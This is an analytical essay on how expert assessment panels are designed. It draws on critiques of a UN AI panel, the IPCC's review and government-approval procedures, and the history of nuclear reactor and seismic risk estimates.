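Some philosophers of science think a panel should not aim for consensus. Miriam Solomon argues that dissent is valuable because dissenters often know about particular data or have insights that get lost when a group works towards agreement. Groups in the student experiments on hidden information lost facts in much this way. She thinks a panel can sometimes do better by collecting members' separate judgements than by talking until they agree.

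John Beatty and Alfred Moore object to treating unanimity as the test of whether to believe scientists. If the public expects scientists to agree, scientists have a reason to hide their disagreements, and readers lose useful information. Beatty and Moore think the quality of the discussion matters more, and that having a minority the others cannot ignore improves it. Members of that minority can accept a statement as the group's position because the group heard their arguments fairly, while still saying openly that they think it is wrong.

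The main argument against publishing dissent is that governments and companies that dislike a finding can quote the dissent and ignore the majority. A footnote may also make one eccentric member's objection look as important as an objection from a third of the panel. Unanimity is also a useful signal if the members reached the same conclusion separately.

These reasons justify reporting dissent carefully, with numbers and evidence, but not leaving it out. A minister who knows that 38 members accept a finding and two reject it, and knows their reasons, is harder to mislead than one who knows only that there was broad consensus. Outsiders who want to exploit a disagreement can usually find a dissenting expert even if the report doesn't mention the dissent.

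### The Umeå criticism

A week after the UN report came out, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden published a similar criticism, *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). They accept the members' integrity but argue that the panel has not shown how it protects its independence. They do not oppose the panel itself, and one of them, Virginia Dignum, served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating it.

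They object that the panel presents a "smoothed" consensus instead of making contested questions visible. They slightly misquote the panel as stating that "no member endorses every point". The panel wrote that no member "is expected to" do so, which means that many might. The objection is still sound, because readers can't learn from either wording what members disagreed about.

Tucker and colleagues also object that the panel did not explain how it chose and ranked its topics. In their view, the panel emphasizes advanced AI and catastrophic risk, covers the inequalities and everyday harms of existing systems in much less depth, and so reflects the research interests of some prominent members.

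The table of contents supports this only weakly. The chapters on human rights, information, democracy, culture and child safety take up about five pages, compared with about three for security, systems and the environment. Page counts are a crude measure of emphasis, but these don't suggest neglect. The complaint about method is stronger, because the panel writes that it focuses on "some of the most pressing" risks and opportunities but doesn't explain in the summary how it decided which ones were pressing.

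*UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It* (McNeil, 2026) argues that deciding what counts as a risk or an opportunity always involves political assumptions. McNeil thinks the UN treats the worldwide spread of AI as inevitable, and that the panel shares this outlook. Publishing a method would not make the ranking neutral, but it would give critics like him something specific to dispute.

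The third complaint, from Tucker and colleagues, is that the panel's claims about capabilities rely heavily on evidence from developers or people close to them, even though the panel warns that companies largely design their own safety evaluations. They ask how the panel corrects for this. The complaint only partly applies to the chart of test scores, which uses data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that does not build these models. But the chart shows the "best published score" on each test, so some of the results may originally have come from companies. Companies also have reason to exaggerate how capable their models are and to look less hard for safety problems, so one correction would not work for both kinds of test.

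The United Nations requires the panel's members to declare their interests, but the panel has not published the declarations. Tucker and colleagues compare how three other bodies handle this. The European Medicines Agency has a searchable database of individual declarations, the World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change keeps declarations confidential but has a standing committee review them. Tucker and colleagues recommend the most open of these approaches because the UN panel warns about concentrated power in the AI industry.

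It is fairly clear that governments do not filter the panel's text, though this has been questioned. Governments have no right to approve it, and the panel's members state that they had full discretion over the content.

### Five remedies, and what the panel can say in reply

Tucker and colleagues propose five changes. They assign the first three to the panel and the other two to governments and the UN Secretariat.

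| Proposed change | Position so far |
|---|---|
| Publish how the panel assesses evidence, sets priorities and handles disputes, including the threshold for consensus | The report claims "broad consensus" without defining it |
| Publish meeting summaries, records of deliberation, evidence submissions and replies to expert feedback | Bengio described the process to governments in June |
| Present competing views with the evidence for each, and use consistent terms for confidence | The executive summary mentions no disagreement among experts |
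| Publish members' interests and donors' amounts and conditions, and set up a conflict-of-interest committee with recusal rules | Members disclose interests to the UN, and the report names donors without amounts |
| Pool or ring-fence funding, and separate the scientific work from the secretariat | The UN says the secretariat does not direct the science |

The panel's best defence is that Guterres gave it only a few months. The members also had little to start from. As Tony Oweke explains for the Council on Foreign Relations, governments could not agree on detailed principles and adopted a vague resolution instead. The co-chairs and any vice-chairs must therefore work out the rules of procedure themselves.

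That excuses some omissions better than others. Summarising competing views fairly takes time, and so does agreeing on what "likely" or "high confidence" should mean across subjects as different as child safety and cyberattacks. But the panel could define broad consensus in one sentence. Members have already had to declare their interests, so publishing the declarations would take little work, although some members may not have consented to publication.

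Publishing records of deliberation is the riskiest proposal, because members may speak less freely if their governments or employers can read who said what, and the real discussion might then move to private messages. Minutes without names would reveal the main disputes with less risk.

The fifth remedy would bring the arrangements closer to what some governments originally wanted. According to Oweke, these governments were unwilling to leave the secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and wanted to use the expertise of several UN bodies. That office now coordinates the secretariat, which includes members from two other agencies. Tucker and colleagues want a firewall because the office has its own policy mandate. The UN says it does not direct the science, which may well be true, but outsiders cannot check.

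The panel does not appear to have replied directly to the five proposals. In its September press release, it only repeated assurances about the UN's role that it had given before the criticism.

But the dispute over interests has continued. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported on 25 September that the panel has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. These ties do not show that anyone changed the panel's text. But the panel had released its assessment of an incident at OpenAI four days earlier, and without published declarations, readers cannot check whether any members who worked on it had connections to the company's funders.

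## What does climate assessment show about panel design?

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. It reviews published studies but does no new research, and governments use the results in climate negotiations. The IPCC is old enough that outsiders can compare some of its early projections with what happened, which nobody can yet do for the AI panels. It also publishes its drafts, so researchers can sometimes show how a specific rule changed a conclusion.

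In IPCC documents, "the Panel" means the 195 member governments, not the scientists. The scientists work in three groups, which cover the physical climate (Working Group I), impacts and adaptation (Working Group II), and ways to limit emissions (Working Group III).

### How the IPCC chooses and reviews its authors

Under the procedures in IPCC (2013), each report starts with a meeting of experts who draft an outline. Governments then agree on the outline, schedule and budget, and nominate possible authors. Accredited observer organisations can also nominate people, so scientists can be nominated without their government's support (InterAcademy Partnership, 2025).

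Governments elect a bureau of climate experts for the whole assessment, and this bureau makes the final choice of authors. It can also pick people nobody nominated if it knows their publications. It must aim for a range of scientific views, regional and gender balance, and a mix of newcomers and experienced authors.

Governments can influence an IPCC report well before anyone writes it. *Politics of Approval*, a scholarly chapter on the IPCC, traces their attempts to do so back to the election of the bureau and the approval of the outline. The replacement of Robert Watson as chair in 2002 was an unusually visible example.

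IPCC drafts go through three rounds of review. Outside experts comment on the first draft, normally over eight weeks. Experts and governments comment on the second, and governments then comment on the final draft of the summary. Each chapter normally has two to four review editors, who check that the authors have considered every substantive comment and who cannot write or review that material. Once the report is final, the IPCC publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies. Readers can therefore check whether a government asked for a caveat, which readers of the *International AI Safety Report* cannot do.

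The table shows the scale of the IPCC's 2021 Working Group I report, part of its sixth assessment. The figures come from the IPCC's authors page and an IPCC infographic on the process.

| Working Group I, sixth assessment | Number |
|---|---|
| Coordinating lead authors | 31 |
| Lead authors | 167 |
| Review editors | 36 |
| Expert reviewers | 1,891 |
| Governments that took part in the review | 47 |
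| Comments in the first round | 23,462 |
| Comments in the second round | 51,387 |
| Comments in the third round | 3,158 |
| Publications assessed | About 14,000 |
| Pages in the full report | About 2,500 |
| Pages in the summary for policymakers | About 30 |

The usual figure of 234 authors includes review editors. Without them, 198 people led the writing, with help from contributing authors. They received 78,007 comments, or about 394 per writer. At ten minutes per comment, these would take each writer about 66 hours of unpaid work. The report's 13 chapters averaged about 15 writers each, slightly more than elicitation guides recommend.

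This workload affects who is willing to write. In the *IPCC WGI AR6 Authors Survey Report* (2023), authors and review editors complained that outdated tools made them merge spreadsheets and sometimes answer the same comment twice. Chan, Carraro and colleagues (2016), drawing on their own work for the previous assessment, warn that inefficient procedures and limits on what reports can cover increasingly discourage the best-qualified climate economists from taking part. More review can improve a draft but make it harder to recruit good authors for the next one.

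### Accepting a chapter and approving a sentence

Governments "accept" the chapters of the long report, which means they consider them comprehensive, objective and balanced but have not discussed each line. They "approve" its summary for policymakers line by line. For the short synthesis report that closes each assessment, the rules give governments five to seven working days to approve a summary of five to ten pages and go through a longer text section by section.

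The IPCC works by consensus, so "any diplomat can veto any sentence", as the economist Charles Kolstad says in *Data Deleted From UN Climate Report Highlight Controversies* (Howard, 2014). IPCC authors attend the session where the summary is approved to make sure that it still matches the chapters. They may also edit the chapters afterwards to match the approved summary, but they have to list those changes in writing.

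The main argument for this procedure is that governments can't easily reject findings they have approved, but they sometimes do. In 2018 governments approved a special report on limiting warming to 1.5°C. Later that year the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait stopped a UN climate summit from officially recognising it, according to The Conversation's *Inside the political struggle at the IPCC*. They were concerned that their approval would look like support for the 1.5°C goal.

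### The ice that the 2007 range left out

In 2007, Working Group I projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s, depending partly on emissions. This range excluded "future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow", as the group stated in its table of projections.

Ice sheets raise the sea level when they melt and when their glaciers slide into the sea faster than snowfall replaces the ice. Satellites had recently shown several glaciers in Greenland and Antarctica speeding up. The models of the time could not reproduce this acceleration, and scientists disagreed about whether it would continue. The panel found no adequate basis in the published literature for a full estimate, so it left future acceleration out of its range for sea-level rise. It noted in the text that the upper end of the range would be 10 to 20 centimetres higher if ice flow increased in step with warming,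 and that it could not give an upper bound for the total rise.

The assessment disclosed the omission. But an engineer designing a sea wall will probably use the 59 centimetres from the table, and may even conclude that the danger has shrunk, because the top of the 2001 range was 88 centimetres.

| Report | Projected rise | Treatment of rapid ice flow |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 9–88 cm by 2100 | Left out the uncertainty about ice flow in West Antarctica |
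| 2007 | 18–59 cm by the 2090s | Left out of the range, with a partial allowance in the text |
| 2013 | 26–82 cm by 2081–2100 | Included, with a warning that a collapse of Antarctic ice could add several tenths of a metre |
| 2021 | 28–101 cm by 2100 | Included, with a separate warning that a rise approaching 2 m could not be ruled out under very high emissions |

The reports used different dates, emissions scenarios and definitions of the range, so the numbers are only roughly comparable.

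Jessica O'Reilly, Naomi Oreskes and Michael Oppenheimer interviewed people involved in the IPCC's 2007 report to find out why it gave no projection for the West Antarctic ice sheet. New observations had made the report's authors less certain, but the interviews also pointed to how the IPCC had selected people and organised them into writing groups. A differently organised panel might therefore have given governments an estimate from the same evidence.

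The glaciologist Jonathan Bamber and the risk specialist Willy Aspinall tried to fill the gap with an elicitation, asking ice-sheet experts for ranges and weighting their answers by performance on seed questions. Their 2013 paper gave a median contribution to sea-level rise from the ice sheets alone of 29 centimetres by 2100, with a 5% chance of more than 84 centimetres.

The result depended heavily on how the experts' answers were combined. Hylke de Vries and Roderik van de Wal reanalysed the same answers with a method that took more account of the experts' disagreement and was less sensitive to outliers. Their high-end estimate was 53 centimetres instead of 84, a difference that would greatly change the flood a coastal planner designs for.

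Bamber, Aspinall and colleagues repeated the exercise with 22 experts and published the results in 2019. If the world warmed by 5°C, the experts' combined median estimate was that the ice sheets would add 51 centimetres to sea level by 2100, with a 5% chance of more than 178 centimetres. In 2021, the IPCC used these judgements as one basis for a set of "low confidence" projections, which it kept separate from the main range.

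That layout handles disagreement better than the 2007 approach did. Readers get both the range that most of the evidence supports and the worst case, with a label showing how weak the evidence for the worst case is. An AI panel could treat loss of control the same way. It would still need numbers, from an elicitation or another source, and would have to explain how much they changed under a different aggregation rule.

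### What governments removed in Berlin

In April 2014, representatives of 107 governments met in Berlin to approve the summary of Working Group III's report on reducing emissions. Observers recorded the arguments in the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014), so outsiders can compare drafts, objections and results.

| Draft | Objection | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions rose faster in 2000–2010 than in any of the previous three decades | China and Canada questioned the accuracy, and Saudi Arabia and India wanted a longer period | Emissions kept rising from 1970 to 2010, with larger increases towards the end |
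| Burning fossil fuels caused 80% of the growth in emissions from 2000 to 2010 | Saudi Arabia wanted a longer period and no mention of fossil fuels | Fossil fuels and industrial processes caused about 78% of the growth since 1970, and a similar share since 2000 |
| Scenarios likely to keep warming below 2°C need global cuts of 40–70% by 2050 | Several developing countries called the numbers prescriptive | The numbers stayed, beside those for weaker targets |
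| Four charts show emissions by region or by countries' income | Several developing countries rejected the income groups | Governments deleted the charts, the related text and the references to the chapters behind it |

In the first three cases, governments made the text clumsier but kept most of the information. The fourth dispute lasted three days. The authors had sorted countries into four income groups because income explained a country's emissions better than any other indicator they assessed. Opponents replied that the World Bank had designed the groups for other purposes, and that a country's present income does not indicate its past emissions. They also expected negotiators to use the groups to divide up responsibilities in the next climate treaty. The authors offered to keep similar groups and drop the word "income", but some governments still refused.

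According to *IPCC authors discuss how science meets politics* (Pidcock, 2014), the deleted material showed that emissions had begun to level off in industrialised countries while growing quickly in upper-middle-income countries. David Victor, one of the authors, told Howard that the objecting countries included Brazil, China, Malaysia and Saudi Arabia.

Governments cut an even larger share of a section on international cooperation, removing almost 75% of the text after two hours in a small negotiating group. Robert Stavins, who had spent five years co-leading the underlying chapter, described the session in *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?* (2014). In a follow-up article for Resources, *Understanding the IPCC*, he wrote that governments had found passages inconsistent with their national interests but had not questioned the text's scientific validity. He told the Rainforest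 Journalism Fund that he accepted the cuts because he feared governments would otherwise reject the whole summary.

The people involved drew different lessons in *Science* that July. Victor and colleagues complained that a few countries can block findings that many scientists consider robust. Navroz Dubash and colleagues, who also helped write the report, thought government approval was worth keeping because it gives IPCC reports more influence than ordinary technical reports. They wanted scientists and governments to talk earlier. Victor doubted that this would have helped, since almost none of the 38,000 comments on the drafts contained any hint of the dispute over country data.

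Ottmar Edenhofer, a co-chair of Working Group III, denied that the result was a summary by policymakers. But he warned that the IPCC would become less relevant if it could not present assessments of climate policies in approved summaries (Potsdam Institute's *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments* (2014)). His defence is fair for the text that remained, and the chapters and technical summary kept all the deleted findings. Most officials read only the summary, though, and it no longer included the references that would have led them to some of the missing material.

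Governments can sometimes add findings to the summary, although Chris Field, who co-chaired another working group, said that only scientists can add them, while both can remove them (Associated Press' *UN climate report balances science and politics* (2014)). In Berlin, the United States obtained a new sentence about gases other than carbon dioxide after the authors checked what the literature supported. Government review has lengthened recent summaries by 17% to 53%, and they have shrunk mainly where governments could not agree on a sensitive subject. Ministers therefore usually get a longer and more heavily qualified summary, and the exceptions tend to be the subjects on which governments most want to avoid scrutiny.

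### What readers understand by "very likely"

To stop authors from using words such as "likely" in different ways, the IPCC gives each term a fixed range of probabilities.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

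Authors also rate confidence on a separate scale, from very low to very high, based on how strong the evidence is and how much experts agree.

The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues tested whether readers understand the probability terms. In a 2009 study, 223 volunteers read sentences from the IPCC's 2007 reports and estimated the probability each one expressed. Their estimates often fell outside the official ranges, even when they could see the IPCC's definitions. A 2014 study tested more than 10,000 people in 24 countries and 17 languages. In almost every sample, readers took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Their estimates were more accurate when each sentence gave the numerical range beside the term.

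These were members of the public, and a minister's scientific advisers may interpret the terms more accurately. An adviser who takes "very likely" to mean 70% will underestimate a danger that the panel put above 90%, and one who takes "very unlikely" to mean 25% will overestimate a danger that the panel put below 10%. Many of the gravest AI risks would be described as "very unlikely" if a panel judged them improbable, so even careful wording could leave readers more alarmed than the panel's members.

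The researchers at Umeå University asked the UN AI panel to use consistent terms for confidence. Budescu's results suggest that consistency would not be enough, and that the panel should also state in the sentence what each term means in numbers. This would add only a few characters, but agreeing on the numbers would be much harder.

### Do climate scientists understate the danger?

In a 2013 paper, Brysse, O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer argued that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". They pointed to several changes that had happened faster than IPCC reports projected, and suggested that scientists' restraint and scepticism lead them to make less alarming estimates. Researchers may also lose more credibility for a false alarm than for failing to predict a real disaster.

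The 2007 sea-level range fits this explanation, as does the loss of Arctic sea ice, which outpaced most models in the early 2000s. Line-by-line approval gives governments another way to tone down a summary. Field thought this approval process helped explain why IPCC findings always feel "so measured and carefully couched".

Climate models have not consistently underestimated warming. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues compared 17 model projections, published between 1970 and 2007, with the warming that followed. Ten matched the observations, and 14 did once the researchers corrected for differences between assumed and actual emissions and other influences on the climate. They found no systematic error in either direction. Over the short period from 1998 to 2012, 111 of the 114 simulations that the IPCC examined showed faster warming than thermometers recorded.

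The IPCC's most embarrassing mistake greatly exaggerated how quickly Himalayan glaciers would disappear. A 2007 Working Group II chapter gave a very high likelihood that they would be gone by 2035 if warming continued at the same rate. The date came from a report by the campaign group WWF.

Brysse and colleagues acknowledged that overestimates occur, but thought them less common than underestimates. A list of underestimates can't show this, because even an unbiased panel will produce some. If a well-calibrated panel gives 20 independent "likely" ranges, about seven outcomes should fall outside them, roughly half of them milder than projected and half worse. The probability that all seven would be worse is 1 in 128, so chance would be a poor explanation for that result. Nobody appears to have scored a full, representative set of IPCC projections in this way.

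The evidence therefore suggests that climate panels tend to understate some poorly understood processes, especially when authors leave out what they can't quantify. It does not justify adding a fixed margin to every finding. Maria Ressa's claim that the UN AI panel's report is a "floor" would need similar evidence for each finding.

### The reforms that followed the glacier error

Some reviewers had questioned the glacier passage before publication, but the authors did not correct it. The mistake drew worldwide attention in early 2010. The UN Secretary-General and the IPCC's chair then asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures.

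Its August 2010 report recommended changes to management, communications, participant selection and the handling of uncertainty. Governments took almost two years to finish responding, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. They agreed rules on errors and on sources outside scientific journals in October 2010, and a conflict-of-interest policy and an executive committee in May 2011. That November they added a disclosure form and revised the report procedures, and in June 2012 they approved a communications strategy.

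The contents list in IPCC (2011) shows that the November 2011 decisions also dealt with anonymous expert review, but the amended rules still require reports to credit reviewers by name. Naming reviewers makes them more accountable, but it may also make a young researcher hesitate to criticise a senior author who could later assess her grant application.

The IPCC adopted its conflict-of-interest policy 23 years after it was founded, whereas members of the UN AI panel had to disclose their interests from the start. The UN panel can also easily copy the IPCC's rule on errors, which would be one of the most useful procedures for a panel that issues "advance unedited" briefs.

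### Where the authors trained

The IPCC counts authors by region, and 41% of those on the 2021 Working Group I report came from developing countries or countries with economies in transition. Their perspectives may differ less than this regional mix suggests. Esteve Corbera and colleagues traced the careers and joint publications of the people who wrote the 2014 report on emissions. Many, including some from other countries, had trained in the United States or the United Kingdom, and a small number regularly wrote papers together. The researchers doubted that wider geographical participation had broadened the range of views as much as people assumed.

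Shared training probably raises the correlation between experts' errors, and the UN AI panel could have the same problem.

The literature the IPCC cites is narrower still. Carbon Brief's *What 13,500 citations reveal about the IPCC's climate science report* estimates that 11 references in the 2021 Working Group I report were in a language other than English, though IPCC authors may have read work in other languages without citing it. *Order of Scientific Assessment*, a chapter on the IPCC's authors, argues that relations among them mirror broader patterns of economic and cultural dominance. A panel gains less from appointing a scientist from Senegal if every paper she can cite comes from an English-language journal.

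### Three years of argument about a date

The IPCC selected 664 experts from 111 countries for its seventh assessment in August 2025. Governments had still not agreed when the experts should finish.

Many developed countries, small island states and the least developed countries want all three working group reports by 2028, when governments will review progress under the Paris Agreement. Saudi Arabia, India, China, Russia and Kenya are among those that want more time. In January 2024, governments agreed only that the final synthesis report should appear by late 2029 (Hindustan Times' *IPCC to deliver ‘synthesis’ report only by end of 2029*). In Addis Ababa in October 2026, they failed for the sixth time since 2024 to agree on dates (Asianet Newsable's *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions* (2026)). On 4 December they approved the 2027 budget but again postponed the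 decision on the timetable, until their next in-person meeting (Down To Earth's *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (2026)). That meeting is due in Singapore in March 2027.

Joyce Kimutai, who represents Kenya, argues that a very quick process "wouldn't be inclusive" (*Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026)). Scientists in poorer countries may struggle to publish in time or take leave for unpaid work. Ministers from 35 mostly European and small-island nations blamed "entrenched interests" for the deadlock, according to AFP's *IPCC Urges End To Deadlock Over Climate Science Reports* (2026). Both explanations may be right, since a government that fears the findings can still make an honest argument about workload. Zambia's proposal would address Kimutai's concern and still meet the 2028 deadline, by avoiding overlapping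 reviews and giving developing countries more support.

The negotiations were not very inclusive. The Addis Ababa session ran past its planned end, and some small delegations had to go home. When every decision needs consensus, governments that can afford to keep their diplomats there until the end have an advantage.

Governments have also disputed the outlines. Diána Ürge-Vorsatz, a vice-chair of the IPCC, wrote that in early 2025 delegates had questioned, replaced or deleted terms such as "fossil fuels" and "Paris Agreement" in working documents (Portfolio's *Óriási károkat okozhat Trump lépése a globális klímaügynek* (2025)). Cutting a subject from an outline attracts less attention than deleting a finished chart, and it leaves readers without a chapter on that subject.

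The United States, long the IPCC's largest funder, stayed away from that meeting in Hangzhou (Dawn's *Nations fail to break deadlock on UN climate report timing*). In January 2026, President Trump ordered the country's withdrawal from the IPCC. American scientists can still take part because a group of universities with observer status had nominated them through the second route. If only governments could nominate experts, the IPCC could have lost access to much of the world's climate expertise when one country changed its policy.

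### How far AI panels can copy the IPCC

Climate scientists can calculate how much heat extra carbon dioxide traps, and they can test their models' results for the past century against temperature records that go back to the 1850s. When the IPCC calls a level of warming "likely", it relies partly on models tested this way. AI researchers have no comparable theory of how a system's behaviour changes as it becomes more capable, and no long series of measurements. If an AI panel used the IPCC's terms, "likely" would look equally scientific but would mostly express the members' judgement.

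The collapse of an ice sheet is the closest climate parallel to loss of control over AI, because nobody has watched a large ice sheet collapse. Ice-sheet specialists disagreed widely, and the choice of aggregation rule moved the high-end estimate of sea-level rise by 31 centimetres, even though physical laws limit how fast ice can flow. No such laws constrain estimates of how a future AI system will behave, so AI panels should expect their results to depend even more on who takes part and how organisers combine the answers.

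The IPCC's full procedure is also too slow for AI. The bureaux chose Working Group I's authors in January 2018, and governments approved the summary in August 2021. The UN AI panel cites two rates of growth in the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete. At the slower rate, a doubling every seven months, that length would grow about 70-fold over the same period. An AI panel could adopt the parts of the procedure that protect readers most in much less time. It could appoint review editors who do not write for the report, and publish reviewers' comments with the authors' replies, without adding a round of review.

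Line-by-line approval is harder to justify for AI than for climate, because governments competing commercially and militarily over AI could veto sentences about their own companies. Governments can't change the UN AI panel's text as they changed the 2014 summary, but they have already excluded military AI from its scope.

The UN AI panel also has the advantage of having to report every year, so no group of governments can hold a report back by refusing to agree on a date. The IPCC and its biodiversity counterpart each have a plenary of all member states that decides their rules of procedure, as the Council on Foreign Relations explains, and the IPCC's plenary also sets its publication dates. The annual deadline meant that the UN AI panel rushed its first report in July 2026, but officials had it in time for their meeting in Geneva.

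## What does nuclear risk assessment show about panel design?

Since the 1970s, nuclear engineers have tried to estimate the probability of particular disasters, which climate panels seldom have to do. They began with a type of accident that had not yet happened in the reactors they were studying. American officials hired experts to make estimates and other experts to identify the flaws in those estimates, so the nuclear record is unusually good evidence of how procedure can change an estimate.

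### Sixty people and a melted core

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, began a study of the danger reactor accidents posed to the public. Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed it. Sixty people worked on it over three years, mostly at the commission's headquarters, and about ten of them were commission employees. Congress abolished the commission before they finished, and its successor as regulator, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, published the results as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually known by its document number, WASH-1400.

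Reactors of the type Rasmussen's team studied had run for about 200 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year) without a core melting. That record was too short to show whether a core melts once in 1,000 reactor-years or once in a million. The team therefore divided a core melt into smaller failures for which they could find data. They used event trees, which start with a fault such as a broken pipe and follow what happens as each safety system works or fails. They also used fault trees, which work backwards from a safety system's failure to its possible causes.

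Suppose a cooling system has two pumps and one power supply. Each pump fails one time in 100 when operators need it, and the power fails one time in 10,000. Either pump can do the job alone, so cooling fails only if both pumps fail or the power does:

- both pumps fail: 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000
- both pumps or the power fail: about 1/10,000 + 1/10,000 = 1/5,000

If a pipe that makes this cooling necessary breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years, the core melts this way about once in five million reactor-years.

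This calculation assumes that the pumps fail independently. Suppose instead that a tenth of each pump's failures are common-cause failures, which disable both pumps, as when a mechanic makes the same mistake on each. Each pump still fails one time in 100, but the whole system fails about 12 times in 10,000 instead of twice, so a core melt is about six times as likely. Common-cause failures reduce the value of a second pump much as correlated errors reduce the value of another expert.

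Rasmussen's team estimated that a core would melt once in 20,000 reactor-years. For the 100 reactors they expected to be running by about 1980, that meant a one in 200 chance of a meltdown each year. They thought most meltdowns would kill nobody. The executive summary put the chance that an accident at any of the 100 reactors would kill 1,000 or more people soon afterwards at one in a million per year, about the same as the chance that a meteorite would kill that many. It gave the uncertainty in these probabilities as a factor of five in either direction.

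### Seven reviewers and a withdrawn endorsement

In 1977, after Congressman Morris Udall raised doubts about the study, the regulator asked the physicist Harold Lewis to lead a review. His group had only seven members, but they included past critics and defenders of the study as well as people who had taken no part in the dispute. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) supported the use of fault trees and event trees. They could not tell whether the core-melt estimate was too high or too low, but they were certain that Rasmussen's team had understated the uncertainty.

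Some of the faults they found, such as a poor treatment of common-cause failures, made reactors look too safe. Others made reactors look too dangerous, because the team had often chosen pessimistic values, as regulators tend to, and had given operators no credit for improvising. A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975 illustrated both kinds of fault. A worker using a candle to look for air leaks set fire to a seal, and the flames caused a common-cause failure by damaging cables to many safety systems at once. The operators improvised, keeping the reactor cool with pumps meant for other purposes.

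The group also published a disagreement among its members. In a footnote, the physicist Frank von Hippel doubted that the method could show with high confidence that core melts were much rarer than experience alone had proved.

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which electricity companies fund, had also reviewed the study and was less worried. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* argues that the results were too optimistic by a factor of four at most, and probably too pessimistic. But Lewis said in a television interview for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* that he thought Rasmussen himself agreed that his team had greatly understated the uncertainty.

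The commission responded in a policy statement that its chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent to Congress on 18 January. It withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the executive summary and no longer regarded the estimate of overall risk as reliable. Lewis had told the commissioners that the executive summary was a public statement that reactors were safe rather than a real summary, and that nobody should have presented it as part of the report.

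Ten weeks later, part of the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The plant lost feedwater, a valve stuck open and let coolant escape, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. Rasmussen's team had warned that small losses of coolant, human error and disturbances like the loss of feedwater contributed heavily to the risk. According to Lewis and colleagues, the regulator's research and rules did not adequately reflect that warning. The study's list of likely accidents was therefore more useful than its estimate of the total risk, but the estimate received more attention.

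One accident is weak evidence about the accuracy of the estimate. Lewis and colleagues counted about 300 reactor-years of experience with the largest commercial reactors. If a core melts once in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one melt in that time is about 1.5%. If the true rate were five times higher, the chance would still be only about 7%.

The study's draft drew about 90 letters from outsiders, and the regulator counted more than 1,800 pages of comments. But Lewis and colleagues found that the study team had ignored or evaded some sound criticisms, and that the report was so hard to follow that reviewers struggled to check it. They also complained that people now called anything written about reactor safety a "peer comment", which made the useful ones hard to find. The seven reviewers contributed more than most of these letters because they had a year to study the report,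 they disagreed about nuclear power, and the regulator had promised them independence.

### Two answers for the same sites

In 1886 an earthquake wrecked much of Charleston, South Carolina. Almost a century later, the US Geological Survey advised the nuclear regulator that a large earthquake could also strike elsewhere along the eastern seaboard. Two organisations then estimated the earthquake danger at nuclear plants east of the Rocky Mountains. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory worked for the regulator, and EPRI worked for the electricity companies.

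Both used probabilistic seismic hazard analysis, which estimates the chance per year that the ground at a site will shake harder than a given level. Analysts have to combine opinions about earthquakes (where they start, how large they can be and how often they occur) with opinions about how shaking weakens with distance. Eastern earthquakes are rare, so experts can reasonably disagree about all of these.

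Livermore and EPRI ranked the sites by danger in roughly the same order, according to a National Research Council review. But Livermore's mean estimates were consistently higher, sometimes by orders of magnitude. A gap that large could affect whether a plant's owner had to spend heavily on strengthening it. The regulator had paid for the higher estimates and the industry for the lower ones, which gave people reason to suspect bias.

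Livermore's researchers at first found three technical causes. The two groups had counted earthquakes above different minimum sizes and used different models of ground motion, and only Livermore had corrected for local soil. These causes explained how the calculations differed but, as the National Research Council pointed out, not why competent analysts had chosen such different inputs.

The two groups had also organised their experts differently. Livermore questioned individuals, 11 about the sources of earthquakes and five about ground motion, and then combined their answers. EPRI gave the question of sources to six multidisciplinary teams, which worked from a shared set of data. A team can correct one member's mistake before it affects the result, but it can also hide doubt by settling on a compromise.

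At the Savannah River nuclear site in South Carolina, reviewers found faults in both studies. *Risk Engineering Inc Summary Issues* reports that Livermore's experts may have assumed more frequent earthquakes than the historical record supports, so their estimates may have been too high. One of EPRI's teams had not fully accounted for past earthquakes near the site. *Seismic Working Group Meeting of March 11 1991* adds that EPRI may have understated the uncertainty about how shaking weakens with distance, so its estimates were probably too confident.

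### When one expert dominates the mean

According to *Seismic Working Group Meeting of March 11 1991*, the answers of Livermore's fifth ground-motion expert could dominate the highest hazard estimates, especially for sites on rock. Critics questioned this expert's model, which relied on measurements from the western United States to predict shaking in the east.

Livermore had produced 2,750 hazard curves for Savannah River by combining its experts' answers in different ways. The highest curve implied a 1 in 7.6 chance each year of ground shaking above a quarter of the acceleration of gravity, which is hard to believe given how few strong earthquakes the region has had. Yet this curve alone accounted for 13% of the mean, and the highest 21 curves, fewer than 1% of the total, accounted for about half.

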